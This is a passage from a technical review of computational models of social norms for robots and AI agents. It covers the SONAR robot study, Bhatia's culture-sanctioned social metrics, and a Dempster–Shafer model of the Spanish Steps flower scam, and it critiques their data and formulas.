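Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *SONAR*, built and tested a robot control system that stores norms as rules and can adjust some of them. One set of rules gives a social meaning to what the sensors detect, such as that a situation is probably personal if a person is close. Other rules require or forbid actions, such as greeting anyone at a social distance whom the robot has not yet greeted. A third set controls how an action is done, such as speaking quietly in a personal situation. Many of the rules use fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. Two metres can count as "low" distance to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to 0.2, so the robot's behaviour can change gradually as someone approaches.

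The researchers ran SONAR on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each of 25 adults at a Dutch university had one conversation with this robot and another with a version that only chatted, using the same language model but no social rules. The participants performed five tasks in each conversation.

| Participant's task | Robot responded correctly | Responses at the wrong time |
|---|---|---|
| Greet the robot | 96% | 0 |
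| Put on a captain's hat and act as its superior | 100% | 11 |
| Tell it a secret | 72% | 9 |
| Show interest in an object | 52% | 26 |
| Say goodbye | 64% | 3 |

Most of the errors came from misreading the situation. The robot took the role of a subordinate whenever it saw the captain's hat, even if the hat was still on the table. It recognised secrets mainly by keywords, and often misjudged which object a person was interested in. Greeting went well because the robot only had to detect a new person and measure the distance. These results show the risk of letting a single feature activate a norm. Better cameras and newer models would probably have prevented some of the errors, but a rule that ignores who is wearing the hat would still have failed.

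Participants rated the SONAR version as more considerate, and the largest difference was on the question about appropriate behaviour. This is only moderate evidence that the norms helped, because the SONAR version also started conversations, asked questions and made more gestures, and people may simply have preferred a livelier robot. The paper's abstract claims that people trusted it more, but the results section reports no significant difference in trust.

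Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested the updating of norms only in simulation. They gave a robot rules such as keeping a "medium" distance in sociable situations, and it had to learn what "medium" meant in two invented societies, where the average was 0.92 metres and 1 metre respectively. Its estimates quickly came close to the true values, even when it misinterpreted 20 per cent of the situations. But both societies had the same rules, and the robot had no way to discover a new one.

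*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) describes a newer system that can also learn rules. It learns from statements such as "You should not eat in the library", which it divides into a behaviour, a context and a verdict. It resolves conflicts between one person's statements, and estimates what a population believes from what its members say, allowing for ambiguity and unreliable speakers. In one demonstration, the program refuses to tell Jan what Karli likes because Karli considers this impermissible. A separate moral reasoner is meant to stop it from adopting harmful norms. As the Nigerian survey showed, a system that learns from statements must also distinguish people's own views from those they attribute to their neighbours.

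### Norms for people and norms for machines

All these methods start from norms that people apply to each other, and a robot's role may be different. *Social appropriateness in HMI* (human-machine interaction) leaves open whether findings about people carry over to machines. It proposes the Five Factors of Social Appropriateness (FASA) model, which draws on several disciplines to define appropriateness and build it into technical systems. As a conceptual framework, FASA is more useful for checking what a design has left out than for calculating a judgement. NormBank and SONAR provide entries and rules that a program can use, but somebody still has to decide whether each norm applies to a machine.

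Of SONAR's 25 participants, 92 per cent agreed that a companion robot should be aware of social norms, but only 28 per cent agreed that it should behave like a human. People may therefore expect a robot to know the norms for guests at a dinner without expecting it to act as a guest. A designer could repeat the picture experiments with a robot in the scene and ask what the robot is supposed to do.

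### Mixed settings, unlisted norms and change

Settings can overlap. One of SONAR's participants told the robot a secret while still wearing the captain's hat. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad count this as a success because the robot both reassured the participant and kept to its role as a subordinate. But their rules conflict here, because the robot should speak quietly in a personal situation and loudly to a captain. A compromise might be too loud for a secret. The designers had tried to avoid conflicts by choosing compatible rules, but compatibility becomes harder to check as the number of rules grows.

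In an unfamiliar setting, an agent may have no norm that covers the action it is considering. It then needs a default, either to prohibit such actions or to permit them, and Olson implements planning under both. Prohibiting them could leave a robot unable to do much, while permitting them could lead it to offend people in ways its designers had not thought of. The agent can also ask, as Malle and colleagues suggest for a goal that matches none of its prescriptions, although asking too often would annoy people.

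Prohibitions are especially likely to be missing from an agent's knowledge of norms, because people list fewer of them and observation rarely reveals them. The agent may therefore know least about the norms whose violation would cause the most offence. Language models may fill some of these gaps, because people complain in writing about behaviour they would never think to forbid in advance.

Norms also change, and an agent has to decide how quickly to update its estimates. Suppose it has 1,000 old observations that put a norm's force at 0.8, and the community then drops the norm completely. After 100 new observations at 0, the average is still 0.73. An agent that used only the latest 40 observations would reach 0 after 40 new ones, but ten dishonest teachers could move its estimate a quarter of the way to any value they chose. Malle and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay as a warning that some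 people will deliberately corrupt a machine that learns from them. They rely on the rest of the community to correct the damage, as it does when children learn from bad teachers.

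## Cultural values as quantities, seen from several points of view

A stored norm covers one action in one kind of setting, so designers have to write or teach many of them. Social calculus instead keeps a running score for each value that matters to the people present, such as politeness, and calculates how each action changes it. Bölöni and colleagues describe each score as a numerical stand-in for a collection of related norms.

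### What counts as a social metric

A culture-sanctioned social metric (CSSM) is a number for how far a person upholds, in an interaction, a value that a culture names and cares about. In Bhatia's definition, a metric qualifies if the culture

1. has a name for it,
2. supplies an informal way to evaluate it,
3. expects its members to keep evaluating it, both for themselves and for the people who matter around them, and
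4. has rules of conduct that depend on it.

Politeness meets all four conditions in many cultures. Parents teach children the word and which behaviour counts as polite, adults notice each other's politeness as they talk, and people expect an apology from someone who has been rude. Hunger may change how a person behaves, but manners do not require friends to keep track of it, so it is not a CSSM. The definition does not require people to obey the rules, and someone who jumps a queue usually knows that the others disapprove.

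Bhatia calls metrics such as money and time tangible because an agent can measure them. Intangible metrics, such as dignity, politeness and face (roughly, a person's standing in the eyes of others), exist only because the people of a culture recognise them, and no instrument can measure them. The distinction is not sharp, since people also interpret tangible metrics. A ten-minute wait, for example, may be an insult in one place and normal in another. An action can also raise one metric and lower another. Giving a gift raises the giver's generosity but lowers their wealth. Bhatia does not assume that people can freely convert one metric into another, so an agent has to track each one separately.

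Bhatia proposes quantifying an intangible metric by asking people who know the culture. A researcher chooses a scale, such as 0 to 100, and writes short stories set in familiar places. Readers rate, say, a shopkeeper's politeness and describe his behaviour in two words. The researcher can then work out where words such as "curt" or "gracious" fall on the scale, and reuse those values for the same culture and metric. The procedure doesn't establish that a score of 80 means twice as much politeness as a score of 40, so the order of the scores is more reliable than the distances between them.

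### Who is judging whom

People often make a gesture of respect partly for the benefit of bystanders, so a single politeness score per person is not enough. Bhatia identifies each score by five things:

CSSM(culture, metric, subject, perspective agent, estimator)

The *culture* determines how people evaluate the metric and which rules go with it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives the example of smiling at strangers, which may seem warm in one society and rude or flirtatious in another.

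The *metric* is the name of the value, and it has a definite meaning only within its culture. According to Bhatia, "dignity" has different rules in different English-speaking cultures, and its dictionary translations into Urdu, Hindi and Hungarian may differ even more. Distant cultures can also have very similar metrics. Bhatia mentions the "cultures of honour" of the Scottish Highlands, the Bedouins of the Sahara and the southern United States.

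The *subject* is the person whose politeness or dignity is in question, and the *perspective agent* is the person from whose point of view the subject is seen. The perspective agent need not take part in the action. In a story from *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Martha wants to call Kisho but decides against it after considering whether he or his partner would be offended. The partner is a perspective agent here, even though the call would be between Martha and Kisho.

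The *estimator* is the person or machine that estimates the perspective agent's view. One person can fill all three roles, and a crowd can fill a role collectively.

Suppose John arrives half an hour late for dinner with Mary. He sent a message to warn her, but it never reached her. With invented numbers on a scale of 0 to 100, John's politeness might look like this:

| Score | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
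| CSSM(Western, politeness, John, John, John) | How polite John thinks he is | 70 |
| CSSM(Western, politeness, John, Mary, John) | How polite John thinks Mary finds him | 70 |
| CSSM(Western, politeness, John, Mary, Mary) | How polite Mary finds him | 40 |
| CSSM(Western, politeness, John, John, Mary) | How polite Mary thinks John considers himself | 40 |

John will act on his own estimate of 70 because he does not know that Mary's is 40, so he may apologise too little. An agent that kept only one score for John's politeness could not predict this.

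In Bhatia's example for two cultures, János, a Hungarian businessman in China, publicly admits to his business partner Chen that he made a mistake in a purchase order. Chen estimates how much face János thinks he has, which is CSSM(Chinese, face, János, János, Chen), and may not understand why János would do this to himself. CSSM(Hungarian, face, János, János, János) is undefined, because Hungarian culture does not recognise face as a metric. CSSM(Chinese, face, János, János, János) is defined, but János cannot work it out because he does not know the Chinese rules. Chen may still step in to save János's face, and János may never notice. An agent that modelled only the values János holds would not predict Chen's intervention.

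A score can affect what happens only if the estimator knows the culture and believes that the perspective agent knows it too. Chen's belief about János is false, but it still guides what Chen does. If Chen learned that János had never heard of face, he could stop worrying about János's own view of it. He might still worry about how Chinese colleagues saw János.

For politeness alone, six dinner guests give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 scores, one for each combination of subject, perspective agent and estimator, and nobody keeps track of them all. Bhatia expects people to give priority to themselves and those close to them, and to notice loud or large gestures first. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* observes that judging appropriateness across cultures takes more effort, so people are probably less likely to work out how someone from another culture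 sees things. An agent therefore should not assume that everyone present has judged everything.

### Beliefs about the situation

John's and Mary's scores differ because they believe different things about one fact, whether Mary received a warning. A concrete belief is what someone believes about a yes-or-no fact of the situation. Bhatia writes it as

CB(scenario, question, perspective agent, estimator)

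and gives it a value between 0 and 1. For the question "Has Mary received a warning?", CB(dinner, question, Mary, John) is close to 1, because John thinks she believes so. CB(dinner, question, Mary, Mary) is 0.

The model includes only questions that meet three conditions. An observer who had seen everything could answer the question by a definite procedure, at least one person in the encounter has to keep track of the answer, and the answer affects a social metric or a rule of conduct. Sometimes the observer can answer just by looking, as when the question is whether someone is holding a flower. To know whether two people have agreed on a sale, the observer must also have seen one of them name a price and the other accept it. Bölöni and colleagues limit the model to such questions because human beliefs in general are hard to reason about, and they think norms usually depend on circumstances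 rather than on people's deeper convictions.

Concrete beliefs belong to the scenario because whether Mary received a message doesn't depend on culture. A Hungarian guest and a Chinese guest might disagree about how rude John was, but they should agree about the message if both have seen her phone. The question also matters only for this dinner, unlike politeness, which matters at every one. A concrete belief has no slot for a subject because it may be about anything, such as whether it is raining.

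Whether a nod completes a sale depends on local custom, so the question cannot be fully separated from culture. Two people from different cultures can see the same nod, miss nothing, and still disagree about whether there is a sale. An agent that works across cultures may therefore have to record which custom each person is applying.

### The uniformity conjecture

If Mary later saw on John's phone that he had tried to warn her, she would presumably raise her score from 40 to about 70. This assumes that she and John judge lateness in the same way and differed only in what they knew. Bhatia makes the assumption general in the *intra-cultural uniformity conjecture*. Let A and B be two people educated in the same culture C, which has the metric M, and let both be aware of the same series of actions. Take any subject X and any perspective agent Y. If, before the actions,

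CSSM(C, M, X, Y, A) = CSSM(C, M, X, Y, B),

then A's and B's scores will also equal each other after the actions. Put less formally, people of one culture who have the same information reach about the same value.

The conjecture is that people who share a culture evaluate a CSSM similarly, whether or not they obey the norm. A man who shouts at waiters should agree with a man who never would about how rude it is. Bhatia imagines a Westerner in Japan who is impolite without realising it. Two Japanese people, one taking part and one watching, should judge the impoliteness similarly, even if they also know Western manners. The definition of a CSSM gives the conjecture some support, since a shared culture supplies both of them with the same way to evaluate the metric.

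The model is unworkable without the conjecture. A modeller has to supply an action impact function, which gives how much an action changes a metric, for each action and metric. If the conjecture holds, a whole culture with 20 actions and one metric needs only 20 functions. If everyone judged differently, a crowd of 100 would need 2,000, and the agent would have to study each stranger before it could predict anything. People would also have trouble estimating each other's views, because John can put himself in Mary's place only by applying his own way of judging to what he thinks she knows. Bölöni and colleagues use the same reasoning in their flower-selling case when they set the seller's estimate of his client's dignity equal to the client's own.

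It is unclear what would refute the conjecture. If a survey finds disagreement, Bhatia allows the conclusion either that the group contained several cultures or that the metric was not culture-sanctioned, and the conjecture survives both. A researcher could keep dividing a group until everyone in it agreed, but this might end with cultures of one person, and an agent would then have to model each individual. Bhatia doesn't settle how large a culture should be, since the examples include "Western", "US", "British" and "Catholic". The conjecture is therefore useful only if people agree closely within groups that an agent can identify in advance.

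How closely people need to agree depends on how much error an agent can tolerate. If four people rate an act 8, 9, 9 and 10 out of 10, an agent that predicts the average of 9 will typically be off by 0.7. If they rate it 2, 5, 7 and 10, the average is 6 and the typical error is 2.9, so the average would be a poor predictor of any one person's judgement.

### A survey with 97 responses

Bhatia used a survey with 97 responses to test the conjecture and to examine which terms work as metrics. Participants watched roughly two-minute animated clips set in a market beside a military checkpoint in the Syrian border town of Kobane. In one clip, a refugee woman urges a young man to cross the border before soldiers close the gate, but he is grieving for a friend and will not move. A kebab vendor comes over and asks what happened. In the other, an excited customer with five pounds tries to get eight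 pounds' worth of kebabs from the vendor. Half the participants saw a humanoid robot in place of the young man or the customer.

Participants then gave ratings from 1 to 10. For example, they rated how compassionate they thought the woman believed the vendor to be, written CSSM(US, compassion, vendor, woman, participant). Some terms were familiar, such as politeness and dignity, but those that many participants would not know came with a definition. One of these was "sabr", an Islamic virtue of staying steadfast and doing good in adversity.

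Participants agreed closely on how far the soldiers were "sticklers for rules", a US expression for people who insist on following rules to the letter. A very large share gave them very high ratings, although many had not known the expression before. Ratings for compassion varied widely, even though participants were confident that they understood the word. They rated the vendor as more compassionate than the woman, although he gave the young man no help. Female participants gave higher compassion ratings than male ones. Bhatia concludes that compassion is too ambiguous to serve as a metric and suggests splitting it into showing kindness to someone who is suffering and providing help.

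The scene may explain these results as well as the words do. The soldiers are easy to rate for "stickler for rules" because one of them announces that the gate will close in five minutes and warns of a curfew. The vendor asks sympathetic questions but does little else, which makes his "compassion" hard to rate. If he had carried the young man to the gate, the ratings might have been much closer together. The agreement about the soldiers also only weakly supports the conjecture that agreement comes from a shared culture, because the respondents came from several continents and many had just learned the expression.

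The results for sabr raise a similar problem. Bhatia compared participants by the language they mainly spoke and found that the two largest groups, 42 English speakers and 17 speakers of Indian languages, gave very similar ratings. Only two participants mainly spoke Arabic, and Bhatia lists no demographic question about religion. Some speakers of Persian, Turkish or Indian languages may have grown up with the idea of sabr, but the comparison does not separate them from those who first met it in the survey. The similar ratings suggest that outsiders can apply a definition of sabr consistently, but they give little evidence about whether people raised with sabr agree about it.

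The presence of a robot changed how participants rated the people around it. Ratings of the woman's sabr, as she herself would see it, and of the soldiers as sticklers for rules varied more when the robot was in the scene. Ratings of the woman's and the vendor's compassion moved closer together, which Bhatia takes to confirm that social metrics apply to scenes with robots. The wider spread on the other two metrics counts against that conclusion. Participants also rated the woman and the vendor as more compassionate when the dejected figure was a human. Bhatia infers that participants held them to a higher standard when the figure was a robot. A simpler explanation is that the survey defined compassion as a response to suffering, and many people doubt that a robot suffers. Bhatia charts these results without a statistic for agreement, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

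Language is a rough proxy for culture, and the sample was small and unusual. Participants were graduate students and people reached through social networks, two thirds of them men and most with at least a bachelor's degree. Bhatia acknowledges that they came from a higher social class than people in such a market, and that many knew more than one culture, but conjectures that this makes little difference. Some newer evidence suggests that such samples can still be informative about differences between cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, on average 70 per cent of them students. Its results on three measures of values correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with nationally representative surveys. But that survey had a median of 54 ratings for each scenario in each society, whereas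 Bhatia's largest language group had 42 people, split between the human and robot versions. Also, how much people within a society disagree can't be inferred from averages that match across surveys.

The survey did not test the exact conjecture either, which is about people who start with the same score and then learn of the same actions. Participants gave their ratings only after the clip. One participant might rate everybody two points higher than another does, yet react identically to each action. The ratings would then exaggerate their disagreement.

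The survey also did not test whether the ratings could predict behaviour. Both clips stop just before the vendor has to decide what to do. Participants said that politeness, dignity and compassion were important to them in judging a situation and choosing what to do. This fits the idea that people consciously track such metrics, but participants may also have given this answer to make a good impression.

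### Disagreement within cultures

More recent evidence suggests people may disagree most about the culture they know best. *Whose Norms?* (2026) measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more common answer to a scenario. Agreement was lowest when the scenario was set in the participants' own country. This fits earlier findings that people see more variety within their own group than in others and may interpret unfamiliar cultures through simpler ideas. It could also explain why English speakers and speakers of Indian languages gave such similar ratings for sabr. The low agreement is evidence against strict uniformity, but it is not decisive, because some questions asked what participants would choose personally, and the conjecture allows people to choose differently.

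*VideoNorms* (2025) is more favourable to the conjecture. Raters watched clips from US and Chinese television shows and judged whether characters kept or broke a norm. Their agreement reached 0.89 for a US workplace drama and 0.95 for a Chinese one, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But these figures cover only cases where the raters already agreed about which norm applied. People may therefore judge a violation very similarly once they agree on the norm, but still disagree about which norm applies. If so, an agent needs to predict both which norm each observer has in mind and how strictly she will apply it.

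Uniformity within a culture may also vary from one metric to another. Smith, Easterbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Is an Emphasis on Dignity, Honor and Face ...*, asked university students in 24 nations to rate how far their local culture emphasised each of these values. The dignity ratings were related to other attitudes and behaviour more at the level of individuals, while differences between the groups of students were relatively more important for face. If this carries over to judgements of particular actions, one function for a whole culture would work better for face than for dignity. Whether it does is uncertain, because the students rated their culture in general, while the conjecture is about what people did in a particular encounter.

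The conjecture is compatible with some private disagreement. The women in Bicchieri's example who dislike the veil could all give the same score for how modest an unveiled woman would appear, even if none of them minded her going unveiled and each wrongly believed that the others did. An agent that relied only on this score would predict more disapproval than the women feel, although it might correctly predict that they would keep wearing the veil.

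A designer could give each metric an average and a spread for each culture, rather than assume that all members of a culture judge alike. This would still require only one set of functions per culture. The agent could act on the average when the spread was narrow, and look for signs of how the particular person was judging the situation when it was wide.

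## Calculating the effect of an action, step by step

Bölöni and colleagues illustrate social calculus with the flower-selling scam on the Spanish Steps in Rome, calculating how each action affects the metrics and concrete beliefs of the people involved.

The seller first offers a client a bouquet, which she declines. He then holds out a single flower with gestures that suggest it is a gift. If she hesitates, he offers it again, pushes it into her hand or slips it into her bag. He walks a short distance away and waits while she gets used to having it and perhaps takes a picture with it. Then he comes back, rubbing his thumb and forefinger together to ask for money. She tries to return the flower, but he refuses to take it. She either pays or protests so strongly that he gives in. He usually speaks several languages well but pretends not to, so that the trick can pass for a misunderstanding.

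In *The Spanish Steps flower scam*, a short paper on an earlier version of the model, Bölöni had already concluded that the behaviour of the client and the seller is hard to explain as maximising a single quantity, even if their rationality is assumed to be limited.

### The people, the metrics and the two beliefs

The model has four roles: the seller, the client, the client's spouse and the crowd. Only the seller and the client act. The model includes the spouse and the crowd as perspective agents because the client cares how she looks to them. There are 16 types of action, such as offering the flower, waiting and asking for payment. Some have parameters. For example, an attempt to return the flower has a loudness *x* and a rudeness *y*, both from 0 to 1, and a wait has a length in seconds.

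The encounter moves through 14 stages, and the stage determines what can happen next. For example, once the client has tried to return the flower, the seller can take it back or refuse. The stage doesn't include anyone's state of mind, so a client at a given stage may be amused or humiliated. Even if each variable had only ten levels, there would be about 10²⁰ complete states. That is too many to describe one by one, so the modeller writes functions that calculate how each action changes the current state.

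The four metrics are wealth, time, dignity and politeness. Bhatia defines all of them for Western culture. The sellers are usually South Asian and some of the tourists are Japanese, but he found he could explain what people did without adding a second culture. A person loses dignity by being insulted or lied to, by making an emotional scene or by breaking a promise. Politeness covers only speech and gestures. Refusing a gift is impolite, but declining to buy something is not. Western rules partly excuse rudeness to someone who deserves it.

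The last two rules are why the model needs two concrete beliefs. The first is about whether the flower is a gift. If the client believes it is, she will feel rude refusing it. The second is about whether she and the seller have agreed on a sale. Both know they have not, so the relevant belief is what the client thinks the crowd believes. She appears to be breaking a promise if the crowd thinks she agreed to buy the flower, and standing up to a cheat if it doesn't. Because she knows the seller is cheating, she can insult him without feeling impolite, but she may still look impolite to the crowd. Bhatia therefore expects the scam to succeed only rarely on an empty street.

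### Updating a belief

The client has to infer from the seller's behaviour whether the flower is a gift. The model represents her belief by dividing a total mass of 1 into three parts: *t* for "yes", *f* for "no" and *u* for "could be either". Before the offer, all the mass is in *u*. If *t* is 0.4, *f* is 0.1 and *u* is 0.5, the evidence supports "yes" to a degree of 0.4. The plausibility of "yes" is 0.9, the sum of *t* and *u*, because the mass in *u* might still turn out to support "yes".

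This way of representing belief comes from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. Bhatia prefers it to ordinary probability because it also records how confident a person is. Many people who would accept a $5 bet at even odds would refuse the same bet for $500,000, even though probability is often explained as the odds at which someone would bet. Bhatia admits that the theory also sometimes gives counterintuitive results.

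Each action by someone else is new evidence, with its own masses *tₑ*, *fₑ* and *uₑ*. Dempster's rule combines them with the old masses. For a yes-or-no question, it becomes

k = t·fₑ + f·tₑ

t′ = (t·tₑ + t·uₑ + u·tₑ) / (1 − k)

f′ = (f·fₑ + f·uₑ + u·fₑ) / (1 − k)

u′ = u·uₑ / (1 − k)

Here *k* measures the conflict between the old belief and the new evidence. The rule discards the conflicting part and rescales the rest so it adds up to 1.

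Bölöni and colleagues give these masses for the client's belief that the flower is a gift:

| Seller's action | Yes | Could be either | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the flower as a gift | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Forces it on the client | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Waits, for each second | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Asks for payment | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Until the seller asks for money, nothing counts as evidence for "no", so *k* is 0 and the calculation is simple. The offer leaves 0.7 of the mass uncommitted, and each second of waiting multiplies this by 0.95. After *n* seconds, the belief that the flower is a gift is

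t = 1 − 0.7 × 0.95ⁿ.

This gives about 0.34 after one second and 0.68 after 15. If the seller also had to force the flower on her, the belief would start at 0.51 and reach 0.77 after 15 seconds.

Conflict arises when new evidence contradicts a belief. Bölöni and colleagues saw a client notice the seller asking someone else for money and hurry to return his flower. Suppose his belief that the flower was a gift had reached 0.68, and he gave the new evidence a mass of 0.8 for "no" and 0.2 for "could be either". Then *k* is 0.54, and his belief falls to 0.29.

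When the seller asks the client herself for money, the mass for "no" becomes 1, whatever she believed before, and no later evidence can change it. If the seller then said that she could keep the flower as a present, and she treated this as certain proof of a gift, *k* would be 1 and the rule would divide by zero. This problem doesn't arise here because the seller never gives a flower away. An agent that deals with people who change their minds should not treat any single action as certain evidence.

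The masses are also questionable. Bölöni and colleagues say that forcing a flower on someone could count as evidence for or against a gift, yet their table gives no mass to "no". Dempster's rule treats each second of waiting as independent evidence, so the belief reaches 0.97 after a minute, even though one long pause may be only one piece of evidence. The model also calculates the metrics from *t* alone. If *t* is the same, it treats a client with no evidence against a gift like one with strong evidence against it, and so loses the distinction that made the theory attractive.

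### What the crowd seems to believe

Bölöni and colleagues do not give masses for the second belief, the client's estimate of whether the crowd thinks there was a sale. They report that it jumps from 0 to about 0.25 when the client accepts the flower and reaches about 0.68 by the time the seller asks for money 15 seconds later. The masses for the gift question are a reasonable substitute because they give similar values, 0.30 and 0.68. With these masses, the second belief would be about 0.34 if the seller waited only one second before asking for money.

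A crowd is many people, of whom only some may be watching. One method is to add up their separate beliefs, so that each member of a crowd of 100 contributes a hundredth of the total. Bhatia also suggests reducing the weight of each piece of evidence to the share of the crowd that saw it. The two methods can disagree. If the same 40 people out of 100 watch the whole encounter, adding up their beliefs gives 0.27 after 15 seconds. Multiplying the weight of every piece of evidence by 0.4 gives 0.35, which is the average belief in a crowd where each person happens to see 40 per cent of the moments. (Bhatia's printed formula for this makes the masses add up to less than 1, so the remainder has to go to "could be either".)

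The second method is probably more realistic on busy steps, but the scam can work even if both figures are wrong. Bölöni and colleagues think most of the crowd probably never notices the encounter. As long as nobody steps in, only the client's estimate affects what she does, and she may pay because she fears the opinion of people who haven't noticed her.

### Updating a metric

An action impact function can use only the action, its parameters, and the metrics and beliefs that the estimator has in mind. The client's estimate of how polite the crowd thinks she is therefore depends on what she thinks the crowd believes, even if she is wrong.

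For wealth, the function subtracts the price, which the model sets at €5. Dignity is more complicated. Many cultures advise people to overlook trifling offences, and once an offence is very serious, making it worse changes little. A suitable curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Bölöni and colleagues build such curves from a logistic component,

L(x, K, M, B) = K / (1 + e^(−B(x − M))).

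*K* is the limit that the curve approaches. *M* is its midpoint, the value of *x* at which the curve reaches half of *K* and changes fastest. *B* sets its steepness. With *K* = 1, *M* = 0.5 and *B* = 10, the curve rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. With *B* = 1,000, it is effectively a step at *x* = 0.5.

A complete function is a sum of products of these components:

F = Σₖ Πₗ L(xₖₗ, Kₖₗ, Mₖₗ, Bₖₗ)

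Each *xₖₗ* is a parameter of the action, a metric, a belief or the constant 1. Multiplying components lets one factor change the effect of another, so an insult can do more harm when the crowd believes there is a sale. Adding them combines separate effects. Bölöni and colleagues found that one or two components per variable were usually enough.

The logistic form suits politeness better than money. The journal paper also uses logistic components to express paying €5, but this works only for a client whose wealth is near zero. A client with €50 would end up with about €19. Bhatia's dissertation subtracts €5 instead.

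### The cost of a rude attempt

When the client tries to return the flower, her politeness in the eyes of the crowd changes by

Δv = [0.8 + L(y, −0.8, 0, 15)] · X + L(y, −1, 0.95, 15) · L(b, 1, 0.65, 8) · X,

where *b* is the crowd's belief in a sale, as she estimates it, and X = L(x, 50, 0, 0.08) − 25. For loudness between 0 and 1, X is almost exactly equal to *x*. The first term rewards gentle speech and is close to zero for anything rude. The second is the cost of rudeness, which depends on how loud she is and what the crowd believes.

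This version corrects an apparent misprint. The preprint, the journal paper and Bhatia's dissertation all give one number in the last bracket as 100, but it should almost certainly be −100, as in the matching bracket of the first term. With 100, the "−25" in the second X disappears, and the penalty for rudeness is dozens of times larger than it should be. Bhatia's graph of the function confirms the correction. At a loudness of 0.5, its axis runs from −0.4 to 0.4. The corrected function goes no lower than −0.32, while the printed one would fall to about −16.

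The first term has a different problem, which is that it grows with loudness, although Bölöni and colleagues write that speaking louder will not make gentle speech more polite. A hint that the client screams would add more than twice as much politeness as one in an ordinary speaking voice. Removing loudness from that term would fix this and hardly affect the results for rude attempts.

Suppose that the client uses a loud voice (*x* = 0.6) and a targeted insult such as an ethnic slur (*y* = 0.8). The rudeness component is −0.095. If the crowd's belief in a sale is 0.68, the belief component is 0.56, and she loses

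0.6 × 0.095 × 0.56 = 0.032.

If the belief is 0.34, the belief component falls to 0.077 and she loses 0.004. She loses about seven times as much for the same words when the crowd probably thinks she agreed to buy the flower.

The next table gives the change in politeness for the five increasingly rude attempts in one of Bhatia's simulations. The values assume that the crowd's belief stays fixed.

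| Attempt to return the flower | *x* | *y* | Belief in a sale 0.68 | Belief in a sale 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent whisper, suggestion | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Speaking voice, command | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Loud voice, targeted insult | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.032 | −0.004 |
| Shout, worse than an insult | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.144 | −0.020 |
| Scream, close to a threat | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.252 | −0.035 |
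| Total | | | −0.428 | −0.059 |

Almost all the harm comes from the last two attempts. Calm persistence does practically no harm, even if the whole crowd thinks there was a sale.

Dignity depends much less on the crowd. Bhatia's function for the client's dignity in her own eyes is

Δv = L(b, 1, 0, 4) · (S + R),

where S = L(x, −10, 1.2, 15) is the cost of being loud and R is the rudeness component from the politeness function.

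The belief component is already 0.5 when *b* is 0, so a client who screams at an obvious cheat still loses about half the maximum for that outburst. At a belief of 0.34, she loses 85 per cent of what she would lose at 0.68. In this model, other people excuse most of her rudeness when she is in the right, but she excuses little of her own loss of self-control.

### Two encounters in July 2012

Bölöni and colleagues applied the model to two encounters they describe from the Spanish Steps on 6 July 2012. In the first, the seller approached a couple. The man declined the bouquet, but the woman accepted a single flower. The seller waited 15 seconds and asked the man for money. The man quietly suggested that the seller take the flower back. The seller refused, and the man paid.

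In the second encounter, a woman on her own accepted a flower. She was about to leave, so the seller asked for money after only one second. She made the same kind of quiet suggestion, and he refused. She then firmly ordered him to take the flower back, without swearing, and he did.

To explain why the man paid and the second seller gave in, the researchers reran each encounter with a different final decision. In the first simulation, the man makes all five attempts in the table and the seller refuses each time. The man's dignity and the crowd's view of his politeness collapse, while the seller's public standing hardly changes. The researchers conclude that the man paid because carrying on would have harmed him far more than it harmed the seller.

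In the second simulation, the seller refuses twice and the woman becomes ruder. The seller suffers a loss of public dignity that Bhatia calls catastrophic, while the woman's loss is only moderate. The crowd has had little time to conclude that she bought the flower, so the seller looks like a cheat who is forcing a sale. A long argument therefore mainly damages the woman's public dignity if the crowd strongly believes she bought the flower, and the seller's if that belief is weak.

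This is a plausible account of how the wait helps the seller, but the two simulations are not a fair comparison of the clients. The man screams near-threats, whereas the woman stops at a yell and a targeted insult (*x* = 0.7, *y* = 0.8). Her three attempts would have lowered politeness by only about 0.04 even if the crowd's belief had been 0.68, while his five would have lowered it by 0.06 even with a belief of 0.34. So part of the difference between a collapse and a moderate loss comes from how far the researchers made each client go.

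The comparison is sounder for the sellers, because the second seller loses more from two refusals than the first does from five. Neither the journal paper nor the dissertation gives the functions for those refusals, so a reader would have to look for them in the group's software.

The explanation for the man is also incomplete. His next step, an order in an ordinary voice, would have lowered his politeness by about 0.001 and his dignity by about 0.005. A similar order was enough to get the woman out of the sale. In the model, his decision makes sense only if he expected the seller to hold out until he had to scream. He may have expected that, or he may simply have thought a few euros was a small price for ending an awkward scene in front of his partner. The model can't be used to tell which, because it has no rate at which the client would trade money for politeness.

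### Could the model have predicted the outcomes?

Bölöni and colleagues say that it could. It predicts a sale after the 15-second wait and probably a failed sale after the one-second wait. They call these predictions probabilistic and add that they had also seen clients throw the flower on the ground and walk away angry.

Two cases are very little evidence, especially since the researchers already knew both outcomes when they published the functions. A much simpler rule, that clients pay if the seller waits more than ten seconds, also fits both cases. The length of the wait may not have determined either outcome, because the encounters also differed in other ways: one client had a partner watching, while the other was alone and already leaving.

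The researchers also based the functions on their own descriptions rather than on measurements. They described in words how an action should affect a metric, then chose curves of the right general shape and adjusted the parameters until the result matched the description. A good match therefore shows only that they translated their own view accurately, not that tourists or bystanders judge the action that way.

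Many different parameter values would fit the same description. The politeness function puts the midpoint for the crowd's belief at 0.65. If it were 0.85, the man's loss from being rude would still grow as the crowd became more convinced of a sale, but his total loss over five attempts would fall from 0.43 to 0.16, and the researchers might no longer have expected him to pay. To test the model properly, the researchers could fix all the parameters, record a few dozen new encounters up to the moment when the seller asks for money, and predict which clients will pay. The model would need to predict this more accurately than a rule based on waiting time alone.

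### Several clients in a row

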